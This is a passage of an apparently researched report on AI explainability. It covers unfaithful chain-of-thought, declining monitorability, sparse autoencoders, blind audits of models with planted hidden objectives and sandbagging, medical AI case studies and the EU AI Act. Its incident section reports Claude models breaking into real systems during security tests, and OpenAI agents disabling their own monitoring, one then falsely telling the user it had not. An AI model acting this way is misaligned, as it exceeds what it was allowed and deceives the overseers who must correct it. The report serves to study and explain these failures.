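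Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each kind of hint. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer. An answer counted as influenced if it changed to the one in the hint. This happened 10,276 times with the five kinds of hint that consisted of added text.

| What the hint said | How often the reasoning acknowledged it |
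|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The lowest rates are for hints that resemble the contents of a hospital record. Suppose a language model reads a record in which a senior doctor has written "probable sepsis". The model might repeat the doctor's opinion and support it with the patient's fever and low blood pressure. A nurse would then think she had two independent opinions, much as with the sepsis model that responded to doctors' orders for blood tests.

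The percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed between the studies, and the two studies may have defined acknowledgement differently. Even within Young's study, one method of judging the responses gave an overall rate of 69.7% and another gave 82.6%. The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no clear relationship to size. Neither study's figures therefore show how often language models in general acknowledge what influences them. But even the best model failed to acknowledge the hint in about one case in ten.

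Users see less than developers do, and someone who reads only a model's final answer may miss an influence that is plain in its reasoning. In a rough keyword count, signs of the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93.0% and zero.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models' reasoning can be unfaithful even without artificial, planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to opposite questions and supports it with different arguments. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether the first of two rivers is longer, and yes again when asked whether the second is. At least one of the arguments must be wrong, and the pattern suggests that the model was inclined to say yes before it produced either argument.

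Unfaithful reasoning can still be useful, because an auditor can detect cheating from reasoning that tends to mention it, even if that reasoning leaves out other parts of the computation. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that reading a model's reasoning can reveal misbehaviour far better than looking at its actions and outputs alone.

Written reasoning may also be more informative on hard tasks, because a model working near the limit of its ability might need to write down intermediate steps, which an auditor can then read. In the same way, most people can add two small numbers in their heads but need paper to multiply two large ones. This protection weakens as models become able to solve harder problems without writing out the steps.

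### Why written reasoning is becoming less informative

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues called models' written reasoning a new but fragile opportunity for safety monitoring. They recommended that developers consider how the way they build a model would affect whether its reasoning can be monitored. OpenAI's results were still reassuring in March 2026. Models were surprisingly bad at controlling what their reasoning contained, which suggested that they might also be unable to disguise it.

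The latest findings are less reassuring. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how well they control what they write. Models that predicted text better in their initial training were also better at solving problems without writing out the steps, and some design changes improved this ability too. Later training by trial and error, and training on text written by other models, could increase models' control over their written reasoning. OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect proxies for how much an auditor can learn, but concludes that written reasoning will become less informative as models become more intelligent.

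AISI reached a similar conclusion in December from its own tests of new models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make models open to oversight are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. In one test, described in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing out any working. The hardest problems it solved would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the hardest solved by models AISI had tested earlier would take the student about six.

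OpenAI had found that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than that of earlier models, according to the company's report on Astra, quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*.

Developers may be able to slow or partly reverse the trend. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. They measure this by mutual information, which is how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. They tried the training on three models whose reasoning had become less informative for different reasons, and all three improved. However, reasoning can predict an answer without revealing its cause. For example, "The patient has a fever, so this is sepsis" predicts the model's answer even if the model was repeating a senior doctor's opinion.

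### What a sparse autoencoder does

If written reasoning becomes less informative, activations become more important. Researchers once hoped that each neuron would represent one concept. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recalls in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that some neurons did, such as a "car detector" in an image classification model. But most neurons in language models responded to many unrelated words and ideas. Amodei explains that a model can represent more concepts than it has neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each concept, which researchers call superposition.

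A sparse autoencoder is a tool for separating the concepts again. Researchers use it as follows:

1. They run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activations at one stage of the computation. Each word or part of a word gives a long list of numbers.
2. They train a second network, the autoencoder, to turn each list into a much longer one in which almost every entry is zero, and then to rebuild the original list from it.
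3. They collect the passages that make a particular entry large and look for what the passages have in common. The entry is called a "feature", and a person or another AI system gives it a name.
4. They strengthen or weaken the feature inside the language model and check whether the output changes as the name suggests.

In a common version, the training in step 2 minimises:

error in rebuilding the original list + *λ* × total strength of the active features

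The number *λ* sets how strongly the training favours using few features. Suppose a model has only two neurons but represents three concepts. Fever produces the activations (1, 0), bleeding produces (0, 1) and pregnancy produces (0.7, 0.7). If an auditor records (1.4, 1.4), the text might involve both fever and bleeding at strength 1.4, or only pregnancy at strength 2. Both combinations reproduce the activations exactly, but pregnancy has a lower total strength (2 rather than 2.8), so an ideal autoencoder would report pregnancy.

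This is a good guess if most passages involve only a few of the concepts that a model can represent. But it would be wrong for a patient who had both a fever and bleeding. Real autoencoders also rebuild the activations imperfectly, so they leave out some of what the language model uses.

Anthropic used this method to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei estimates that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. When Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This result is better evidence than a plausible label because it shows that the feature affects what the model writes.

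Researchers have also begun to trace how features combine into "circuits". When someone asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which helps activate "Austin". A feature attribution could show that the word "Dallas" mattered, but not that the model used Texas as an intermediate step. As of 2025, researchers had traced only a small number of circuits by hand, and Amodei expects there are millions.

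### Blind audits of models with planted faults

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's faults, so nobody can say what share of them an audit has found. Researchers get around this by planting a fault in a model and asking auditors to find it without telling them what it is.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues deliberately planted a fault in a language model. They trained it to exploit quirks in the scores from reward models, which rate a language model's answers during training as a substitute for human judges. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. They also trained the model not to reveal that it was exploiting these quirks.

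Four teams then investigated the model, and three found the hidden objective. Their methods included testing its behaviour, using interpretability tools and searching its training data. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team that failed had none. Amodei says that some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively. With only four teams and one planted fault, the exercise can't show how much those tools added. But it suggests that outside auditors will often fail if a company doesn't let them see its training data.

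Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same fault in Meta's Llama 3.3 and released the model publicly. Simple questioning failed to uncover the fault. A sparse autoencoder did better. One of its features became active when the model recommended films for no reason, wrote needless decimal places or urged people to vote, and was also active on the training documents that described these quirks.

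This suggests that the model had linked these odd habits internally. In the original Llama model, the feature responded mostly to chemistry and other technical subjects, but also to text about machine learning and AI, which may explain how it became linked to the fault. But the researchers knew what they were looking for, and they say they don't know whether finding the feature would have helped an audit team.

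Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) later compared tools on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They gave 56 models hidden behaviours of 14 kinds, including flattery, inventing citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each investigation ended with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right.

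With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which had another AI system write many varied openings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0% without using activations. Tools that did use activations had mixed effects, depending on how the researchers had planted the behaviour and how thoroughly they had trained the model not to confess. The table shows the average change in the agent's success rate with those tools, in percentage points.

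| How the researchers planted the behaviour | Weaker training against confessing | Stronger training against confessing |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing the behaviour | +6.7 | −3.5 |
| Example conversations showing the behaviour | less than 1 either way | −3.8 |

Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, though they sometimes helped. In one test, an agent found a model's hidden opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 investigations by conversation alone, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 or 15 of 16 with each of three other tools.

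Sometimes a tool revealed the right clue, but the agent failed to use it. One model had learned to cheat at programming by writing the answers a test expected into its code. The autoencoder identified a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The clinicians who saw highlighted bones on a chest X-ray also had to work out what the evidence meant. A more capable agent might have done better, so these results may underestimate what the tools can do now.

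Auditors did worse in a game about "sandbagging", or deliberately underperforming on a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, they examined five models, two of which were sandbagging. They classified only one of the five correctly at first, and two after being allowed to train the models further, while random guessing would average two and a half. AISI concluded that sparse autoencoders and simpler tools for reading activations were useful in this game but fragile and easily confused.

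Researchers planted all these faults, which could make them easier or harder to find than real ones. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues point out that training a model for a narrow purpose leaves unusually clear traces in its activations. But few developers would deliberately train a model to conceal a fault from auditors, so real faults may be less well hidden.

### Whether interpretability can reliably find deception

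Amodei argues that developers need to look inside models because a deceptive model could behave well whenever anyone tested it. He compares relying on behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may reveal something but is obviously unreliable. He hopes for an "MRI for AI", a scan very likely to find many kinds of fault, including deception, attempts to gain power, and weaknesses that let users bypass a model's safeguards. Developers would scan a model, correct its training and scan it again, as a doctor might scan a patient before and after treatment.

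In April 2025, Amodei expected interpretability to reach this point within five to ten years. He worried that extremely capable AI would arrive sooner, possibly in 2026 or 2027, and said Anthropic aimed to have interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. Nanda once shared the view that interpretability was the way to make safeguards highly reliable. He now thinks that view sets a standard for behavioural tests that interpretability can't meet either. Superposition and errors in existing tools prevent confident conclusions, even if a model doesn't try to disguise its activations.

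Readers commenting on Nanda's essay discussed the difficulty of showing that a model is not deceptive. An auditor who finds no signs of deception may have missed them. Understanding 90% or even 99.9% of a model might not be enough, since the deception could lie in the rest. One reader suggested running only the part of the model that people understand. Another replied that existing explanations cover perhaps 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models they describe.

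A reader also made a point in Amodei's favour. Companies put far more effort into making their products sound friendly than researchers put into the models they build for experiments. A commercial model's writing may therefore be a worse guide to its faults than academic tests suggest, and its activations a comparatively better one.

Nanda recommends keeping interpretability in a portfolio of imperfect methods because it may catch what the others miss. An example with invented figures shows why this matters. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 models have a serious hidden fault, and that an audit finds 60% of these but also raises false alarms about 10% of the sound models.

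| | Faulty models | Sound models | Share that is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any audit | 50 | 950 | 5.0% |
| Pass one audit | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| Also pass a second audit that makes independent mistakes | 8 | about 770 | 1.0% |
| Also pass a second audit that misses the same faults | 20 | about 770 | 2.5% |

Passing one audit roughly halves the risk. A second audit halves it again if its mistakes are independent of the first audit's, but doesn't reduce it further if it misses the same faults. Reading activations could therefore be worthwhile even if it found fewer faults than behavioural tests, as long as it found different ones. False alarms are also a problem, as they are for sepsis alerts. The first audit would flag 125 models, 95 of them sound.

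Google DeepMind changed its approach after disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. In *White-box Methods for AI Control*, a conversation from March 2025, Nanda discussed findings that cast doubt on their practical value. He later told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes". A probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to a model's activations to detect one thing, such as whether a user has harmful intentions. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers have to decide in advance what a probe should detect and supply labelled examples, whereas a sparse autoencoder can find concepts they hadn't thought to look for.

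According to Wiblin, who interviewed him for the podcast, Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of the field is probably dead. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, Nanda said that his team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer models. It now chooses problems connected to a specific safety goal and measures progress on tasks that today's models can perform. Nanda cited Anthropic's work on whether Claude could tell that it was being tested, in which a simple method of altering activations had worked better than complex ones.

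Amodei and Nanda disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. Amodei wants to combine scans with other methods, and Nanda revised his essay to acknowledge that Amodei had not called interpretability the only reliable approach. They differ mainly over how reliable interpretability can become. The audits so far support Nanda's view. Results on AuditBench, which several Anthropic researchers helped to produce, are a long way from reliable detection, and 2027 is only weeks away. But Nanda also accepts that AI systems doing research could produce breakthroughs he can't predict, so the audits are weaker evidence about what will be possible in a few years.

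### What this means for an explainability requirement

Language models would easily satisfy a rule that only required an explanation for each output, because they can write a plausible explanation for almost anything. Young's results show that such explanations could be of little value. The rule would at least have to cover the model's reasoning as well as its final answer, and even the reasoning often leaves out what influenced the model.

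A rule requiring faithful explanations would, for now, keep large language models out of every high-stakes use. Under Buijsman's proposal, a hospital could still use a language model to point out passages in a patient's record, as long as a doctor read them and could explain the diagnosis without referring to the model.

Regulators could also require evidence about the model as a whole. In 2025, Amodei thought it was too early to make companies scan their models, because it was unclear what the law should require. He preferred requiring them to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before release. The blind audits suggest a more specific disclosure, in which a company reports how many planted faults its auditors found using the same tools and how many false alarms they raised. Without those figures, a statement that an audit found nothing wrong is hard to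 interpret. Independent auditors would also need access to training data.

Such a rule might also protect written reasoning while it remains useful. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI. A regulator could ask developers to measure how informative a model's reasoning is before and after a major design change, and to justify any decline. If the new design were also more capable, rejecting it would mean giving up that capability, but the trade-off would be visible when the company made the choice.

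Audit results, like the certificates that Afroogh and colleagues want, would not tell a loan applicant why a bank refused her. A bank that used a language model could have it collect facts from her documents, let her correct them, and then apply a published scoring rule that she could read and dispute.

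## Field studies, incident reports and surveys

When researchers plant a fault in a model and ask auditors to find it, they know there is something to find. Field studies, which follow a system in real use, and incident reports describe some of the faults that hospitals and AI companies face without anyone having planted them. These sources are less controlled than experiments and seldom establish what caused a result, but one well-documented case can prove that something is possible.

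### The asthma fault and the ones behind it

The pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as less likely to die came from a mid-1990s project to help hospitals admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts how the project compared several kinds of model. Neural networks were the most accurate. Another method produced written rules, including one that asthma lowered the risk of death. Anyone who read that rule could see the danger of sending patients with asthma home.

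The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma was protective, since the networks were trained on similar records. They knew several ways to correct this, such as retraining the networks without asthma patients. But they shelved the networks because they could not tell what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have survived more often because doctors treated them more aggressively. The researchers instead used logistic regression, a simple formula that gives each input a weight. The formula had also learned that asthma was protective, but changing one weight fixed it.

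This caution meant accepting lower accuracy. A common measure of accuracy is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so random guessing scores 50%. On one set of records, the neural network scored 86% and logistic regression 77%. On another, the gap was only about two percentage points.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the second set, which covered 14,199 patients, with a more flexible kind of interpretable model:

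risk score = baseline + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(asthma) + … + terms for selected pairs of inputs

Each term in the model is a graph that shows how many points a given value adds or subtracts, and a formula converts the total into a probability of death. An average patient had roughly a 10% chance of dying. A fever above 41.5°C can add a full point, which would raise that chance to about 23%.

The asthma pattern appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, probably because these patients got treatment sooner. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account of the work, adds that the old neural network had probably learned similar patterns about chest pain and heart disease, which nobody had known about because the written rules did not cover them. The decision to shelve the networks looks sound in hindsight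 because asthma was not the only problem.

The interpretable model scored 85.8%, compared with 84.3% for logistic regression and 84.9% for the better of two opaque methods. The neural networks of the 1990s had scored about the same as the interpretable model on these records. This supports Rudin's view that people can often get a model they can read without giving up accuracy.

Reading a model has limits too. For a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the same method produced more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues examined only the six that added most to the risk of each of three patients. A graph can also show a strange pattern without showing the reason for it. To explain the asthma pattern, somebody had to know that hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. A fault that looked medically sensible might have gone unnoticed.

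Ordinary accuracy tests would not have exposed the asthma fault because, as London pointed out, the prediction was correct for patients who received the usual care. Caruana (2022) adds in slides for a talk that such a model would suit a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

### A sepsis model that failed a local test

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) found a different fault without looking inside the model. They studied a proprietary sepsis model from Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, that hundreds of hospitals had adopted. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* compares the model's predictions with what happened to patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model scored 63% there on the measure described above, compared with the 76% to 83%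 Epic had reported. The table shows how its alerts would have performed.

| | Patient had sepsis | Patient did not have sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

About one alert in eight was right, which is not very different from COMPOSER's one in five. The more serious failure, shown in the second row, is that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Many of the correct alerts also gave staff little new information, since doctors had been slow to give antibiotics to only 183 of the 843 patients the model caught.

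Any hospital with good records could run this test before relying on a model, and would need only the model's scores from the company. But the test does not show why a model did badly or how to fix it. It also works only if the records contain the right answer to the question that matters. They did for sepsis, but they could not show what would happen to pneumonia patients with asthma without intensive care. Hospitals therefore have reason to want a model they can interpret and to test it on their own patients, since neither safeguard replaces the other.

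### How staff at Duke came to use an opaque alert

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina chose an uninterpretable model for Sepsis Watch, which went into use in November 2018. The "Model Facts" label describes this model. In *The Human Body is a Black Box*, Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) describe how their team developed it. They gave explanations a low priority, partly because medicine has no agreed definition of sepsis and experts reviewing the same cases often disagree. They also compare the model to a blood test, which doctors use knowing how often it is wrong but not exactly how the laboratory produces the result.

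An earlier sepsis alert at Duke had appeared more than 100 times a day for some patients, and staff cancelled 86% of its notifications. At the threshold the team chose for Sepsis Watch, only one high-risk alert in five would be right, so they kept the alerts away from most of the staff. Nurses from the hospital's rapid response team watch the scores on a tablet and telephone the emergency doctor about each high-risk patient. The nurses may not diagnose or treat sepsis independently. The doctor makes those decisions after talking to the nurse, whereas in Henderson an alert led to an order for fluids.

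The team gave staff other grounds for trust. They trained the model on Duke's own records, compared it with the methods other hospitals used, and ran it silently for three months before launch. They presented its failures as well as its successes at staff meetings. The label warns that the model is not interpretable and that it gives no reasons for high scores. Before launch, the team registered a clinical trial with stated goals, discussed switching the system off if it missed them, and set up an outside board to monitor safety. The software also went through a security review.

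After the launch, team members trained nurses individually during their shifts, and a committee of nurses, doctors and managers met monthly to deal with complaints. The developers usually handed over maintenance after a year, but this time they kept responsibility for it. Sendak and colleagues say that clinicians may have trusted the model too much at first and then adjusted. If so, experience brought their trust closer to the model's actual capability, as Lee and See advocate, without any explanation of individual alerts.

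Sendak (2020) reports that Duke had to put significant work into building relationships, defining roles and training staff. A hospital that bought the same software but skipped that work could not expect the same result. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which developed Sepsis Watch, says that Duke has since doubled its score on the three-hour part of the federal sepsis protocol. The score measures whether staff carried out the recommended steps, not whether more patients survived.

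Most of the evidence comes from people with a stake in the system's success, although an independently funded anthropologist also interviewed and observed staff. Duke's experience shows that clinicians can accept an opaque model, but because nobody tried a version with explanations for comparison, it can't show that explanations would have added nothing.

### Radiologists who could not ask the software why

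*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022) is an independent study of opaque AI tools in daily use. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina spent ten months in a large American teaching hospital, where they watched 40 radiologists in three departments, recorded more than 1,000 diagnoses and carried out 33 interviews. The departments used AI to help diagnose lung cancer, diagnose breast cancer and estimate the age of children's bones.

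All three tools used neural networks, had good published results, and gave no reasons for their outputs. Radiologists formed their own opinion first and then clicked to see the AI's results. In all three departments, these often differed from the radiologists' opinions, which made the radiologists less certain. One asked how the tool could distinguish a spot that was a nodule (a small growth that may be cancer) from one that was not. Only the lung department regularly used the AI's results in its final diagnoses. In the other two, radiologists mostly ignored the results or accepted them without much thought.

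The lung radiologists checked the software's answers without knowing how it had reached them. When it marked a spot they had not noticed, they zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring images, changed the contrast, and looked for the same spot on older scans. One radiologist examined three unexpected marks, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Another looked at two marks and recognised both as normal protruding bone. The radiologists ended up more certain than they had been before seeing the AI's results, even when they overruled it.

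The images explain part of the difference. A CT scan consists of many thin slices that a radiologist can view from several angles, so it offers much more to check than an ordinary X-ray or mammogram. This fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' theory that people check advice when checking is easy enough to be worth the effort. Checking still took time, and these radiologists were already overworked, but they did it because they thought the tool detected things they might miss. Senior and junior radiologists used the tools in similar ways, so seniority did not explain the pattern.

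Lebovitz and colleagues recorded how the AI influenced diagnoses at one hospital, but not whether the diagnoses were correct. The lung radiologists' confidence may therefore have been misplaced in some cases, and other radiologists may have been right to ignore a poor tool. Even so, the study weakens the assumption that people need the software's reasons to question its output, since a clear location on a detailed scan was enough. A bare number, such as an estimated bone age, gives a doctor much less to check.

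### What a model's reasoning revealed about four intrusions

Incident reports cover failures of protection, which researchers rarely see in ordinary field studies. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations during security tests. Its longer assessment in September added a fourth incident and revised the explanation of the first three.

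In the tests, a model had to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the instructions, each model had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of them to enter a security company's live database. The repository removed the code within an hour.

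Because the models write out their reasoning between actions, investigators could read a stated reason for every step. Mythos 5's reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted that the model believed this and treated the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September, it had concluded that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed."

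Anthropic changed its mind after rerunning the model from various points in the record, sometimes with altered evidence, and asking it questions during those runs.

| What Anthropic examined | What it found |
|---|---|
| How the original reasoning described the results of each action | It clearly labelled about 1% of them as signs of the real internet. |
| How separate copies of the model judged the same results, shown one at a time | They judged 79% to come from real systems. |
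| What happened if the signs of a real system were clearer, just before the model committed to its plan | Reasoning that the target might be real became far more common (88% of runs, up from about 11%), but the model acted outside the test environment about as often as before (roughly 45%). |
| What happened if a message stated outright that the system was live on the public internet | The model never uploaded the code by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. |
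| Whether the model admitted possible real harm when asked | It did so 13% of the time, or 27% if told that its answer was a private note. |

Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning", meaning that the model interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. In the tests with planted hints, the written reasoning often left out what had influenced the answer. Here the reasoning covered the right question at length, but in the third row of the table, the answer to that question made little difference to what the model did.

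The written record was still useful because it showed investigators where the model had considered that the system might be real. At one such point, the model wrote that uploading the code would then be wrong, but concluded that the system was probably a simulation. Without the record, investigators would have had to guess where to begin their experiments. But rerunning the model with one thing changed is better evidence of what drove its behaviour than the model's own account. The experiments also have weaknesses, since another AI model simulated some of the responses and AI graders classified most of the results. Anthropic says it has more confidence in reading the reasoning and asking questions, because researchers have more experience with those methods.

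Anthropic also examined the model's activations with a tool that translates them into written descriptions. In 44 of the 234 steps where the model called the environment simulated in its reasoning, the descriptions indicated that it was real. The descriptions can include made-up content, so Anthropic treats this only as weak evidence that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state.

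The other incidents offer different lessons. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company in its reasoning, but assumed that attacking it was allowed because the company shared a name with the fictional one. An internal research model recognised that it had entered a real company's system and stopped. Its restraint may have been luck, despite the reassuring record. When Anthropic replayed the run from the point of recognition, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

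A model's written reasoning can mislead automated monitors as well as people. Anthropic tested new monitors that look for sabotage and extreme recklessness partly by reading a model's reasoning after the event. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Other monitors, designed to block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour. A safeguard that relies on a model's explanation therefore needs to be paired with one that works independently of it.

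Anthropic believes that none of these incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended, so preventing them would not have required explaining the models' behavior. Understanding that behavior matters more for preventing future incidents, because a model that acts recklessly when one barrier fails will be dangerous when another does. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic could not find a single root cause in Mythos 5's training.

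The company that built the models wrote this account and decided what to examine, which limits its independence. The company partly addressed this by publishing the full Mythos 5 record and agreeing to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate with access to records and staff. The company's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed the fourth incident. A later search of 481 million found no other cases as serious. But most of those records had nothing to do with security tests, and the search relied on Claude, so four incidents in 481 million records is not a reliable estimate of the risk.

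### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026 OpenAI reported two failures in which AI agents disabled monitoring. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), an agent repairing software switched off automatic alerts to the company's security team. Someone had earlier told it not to send messages while searching the workplace chat system, and it treated this as a reason to suppress the alerts. A second agent was moving a program and removed its monitor so that the program would match another one, then falsely told the user that it had not.

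OpenAI could therefore report a stated reason for each action. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, and had interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken them. Yet the company said it had no "satisfying explanation" for the behaviour. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI was considering whether the agents had been overzealous in following instructions or had a particular tendency to evade monitoring. The agents' words and actions are compatible with both possibilities.

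Clearer instructions might solve much of the problem if the agents were overzealous, but agents that tend to avoid monitoring may find another pretext. OpenAI is developing tests for this tendency. A test could distinguish the two explanations by giving agents tasks that removing a monitor would not help them finish. Meanwhile, the company says it is making monitors harder to disable, which it can do without knowing which explanation is right.

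According to The Korea Times, OpenAI had also seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. An unmonitored agent leaves less evidence, so the failures that matter most for a safety record may be the least likely to appear in it. Companies also decide which incidents to publish and how to describe them. A company that reports many incidents may have worse models than its competitors, or it may have looked harder for failures. These reports are therefore good evidence that such failures happen, but they are a poor guide to how often.

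### What people say they want

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people. Participants liked interpretable AI across many uses, and considered interpretability more important when the stakes were high or the system was allocating something scarce. But when they had to trade interpretability against accuracy, they put accuracy first in those same situations.

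Both sides of the dispute can use this result. London could say that the public agrees with him about the cases that matter most. Rudin could answer that the studies imposed a trade-off that developers can often avoid, and that people clearly want interpretability when they don't have to give up accuracy for it. The participants were also judging hypothetical systems, and their priorities may differ from those of someone whose bank has just refused them a loan and won't say why.

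The University of Melbourne and KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). Only 46% were willing to trust AI systems, although 66% used AI regularly, and 70% thought AI needed regulation. People had more confidence in AI's technical ability than in its safety and security. That fits the argument that good performance is not enough for trust, but it doesn't show that improving safety and security would increase trust, or that the added trust would be justified.

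The answers about AI use at work are more worrying than the low level of trust. Of the employees who used AI, 66% said they had relied on its output without checking it for accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes because of AI. So people can rely on AI heavily while distrusting it in general. A government that tried only to raise trust above 46% might increase unchecked reliance. The survey dates from around the start of 2025, and both AI systems and how people use them have changed a great deal since.

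For *AI Explainability* (2025), MIT Sloan Management Review and the consulting firm BCG asked a panel of AI specialists whether effective human oversight reduces the need for explainability, and most said it does not. A common reason was that the two support each other, since overseers who don't understand a system's output may approve whatever it recommends.

The organisers chose the panel, so its majority does not represent the whole field, and its members gave opinions, not measurements. The hospital cases suggest that the answer depends on what else the overseer can see. At Duke, doctors could examine the patient before acting on an unexplained alert, and the lung radiologists could go back to the scan. The panel's worry applies more strongly to a bank employee who must approve or reject a loan and sees only the applicant's score.

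## What laws and certification rules require

The law partly determines whether that bank employee sees more than a score. Legislators and regulators have written several duties to explain AI, which differ in who has to understand what and in whether they are mainly meant to improve safety or to give individuals a right. Inspectors would also find some duties much easier to check than others.

### What the EU AI Act requires of high-risk systems

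The EU AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. The first is stand-alone systems whose use is listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment. The second is systems that are products, or safety components of products, that EU law already regulates and requires an outside body to assess. This group includes many medical devices, so it would probably include a sepsis alert sold in Europe. The Act calls the company that makes a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer.

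In the European Commission's published text, Article 13 requires providers to make a system transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Providers must supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, known circumstances that could make it dangerous and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of people. Much of this would fit on Sendak and colleagues' "Model Facts" label. Article 13 requires providers to give this information to the hospital, but doesn't require anyone to give it to patients.

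It is debatable whether Article 13 requires full interpretability. The argument that it does rests on Recital 72, part of the law's preamble, which says that deployers should be able to "understand how the AI system works" (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). On this reading, a hospital that cannot follow a model's reasoning cannot properly interpret its alerts.

A narrower reading seems to fit the article's text better, because the article refers to interpreting the output rather than the system. The instructions have to describe a system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", which implies that some lawful systems have no such ability. Recitals help courts interpret an article but do not create duties of their own. A nurse who knows how often COMPOSER's alerts are correct can interpret one in a useful sense without knowing how the model produced it. But the article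 also calls for an "appropriate type and degree of transparency", so a court could still demand more for some uses.

Article 14 of the Commission's text covers human oversight, which is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override that output, and stop the system. The provider also has to help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

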